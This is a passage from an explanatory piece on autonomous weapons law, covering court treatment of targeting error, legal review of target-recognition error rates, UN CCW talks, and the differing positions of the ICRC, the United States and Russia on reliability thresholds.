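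In a later case, against the Croatian general Ante Gotovina, trial judges did use a number, treating shells that landed more than 200 metres from any legitimate target as evidence of an unlawful attack. The appeal judges unanimously rejected the figure in 2012 because the trial judges had not explained how they derived it from the evidence. A lawyer who proposed a limit of one wrong target in 1,000 engagements would also be asked how they derived that figure.

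Both cases concerned how far a round landed from its target, and no court seems to have ruled on the error rate of a target-recognition system. To assess such a system, a legal reviewer would need engineers to estimate how often it mistakes civilian vehicles for tanks in different surroundings. The reviewer might then approve the munition for open desert but forbid its use near towns. Without those estimates, the reviewer would have only the manufacturer's description to go on. The testing would have to be finished beforehand, because ten days is only long enough to read a good test report.

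### The United Nations talks

International talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. The guiding principles that delegations agreed in 2019 call for risk assessments and mitigation measures throughout a weapon's design, development, testing and use. In 2023 the expert group added that states should limit, where necessary, the types of target and the duration, area and scale of an operation. Neither text includes an error rate or specifies how many trials a weapon needs.

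In September 2026 the group agreed on a working characterisation of autonomous weapons, which settled part of what future rules would cover. In November the convention's members gave the group two years to draw up an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Anews reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement, even though Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

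The ICRC regretted that the conference had not ordered immediate negotiations on a binding text, which 163 states had supported in a General Assembly committee in October. It wants to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. The term "unpredictable" is the closest this proposal comes to a measure of reliability, but the ICRC has not proposed a numerical threshold for it. Engineers could set one, for instance by requiring 95% confidence that a weapon strikes something outside its intended class in fewer than one engagement in 1,000.

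The United States has generally preferred voluntary commitments. Its 2023 political declaration on military AI, which dozens of states have endorsed, calls for rigorous testing within well-defined uses but lets each state decide what counts as rigorous. The United States is partly concerned about losing ground to rivals. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* describes pressure from competitors who may build such weapons, but also a growing number of states calling for regulation or a ban.

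Russia has long argued that existing humanitarian law is sufficient and that states should apply it through their own procedures. It has also suggested that autonomous weapons could make fewer mistakes than human operators, but nobody has published the error rates needed to test that claim. In 2025 the United States joined Russia in voting against a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, after supporting similar ones in the two previous years.

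A shared error rate would be hard to enforce even if these governments wanted one. States keep their test results secret, and a government could choose easy trials or retrain the software after an inspection. Limits on time, area and the number of attacks would not make target recognition more accurate, but they would be easier to express in figures. A rule might limit a munition to searching 20 square kilometres for 30 minutes, and investigators who recovered one could check how its software enforced those limits.
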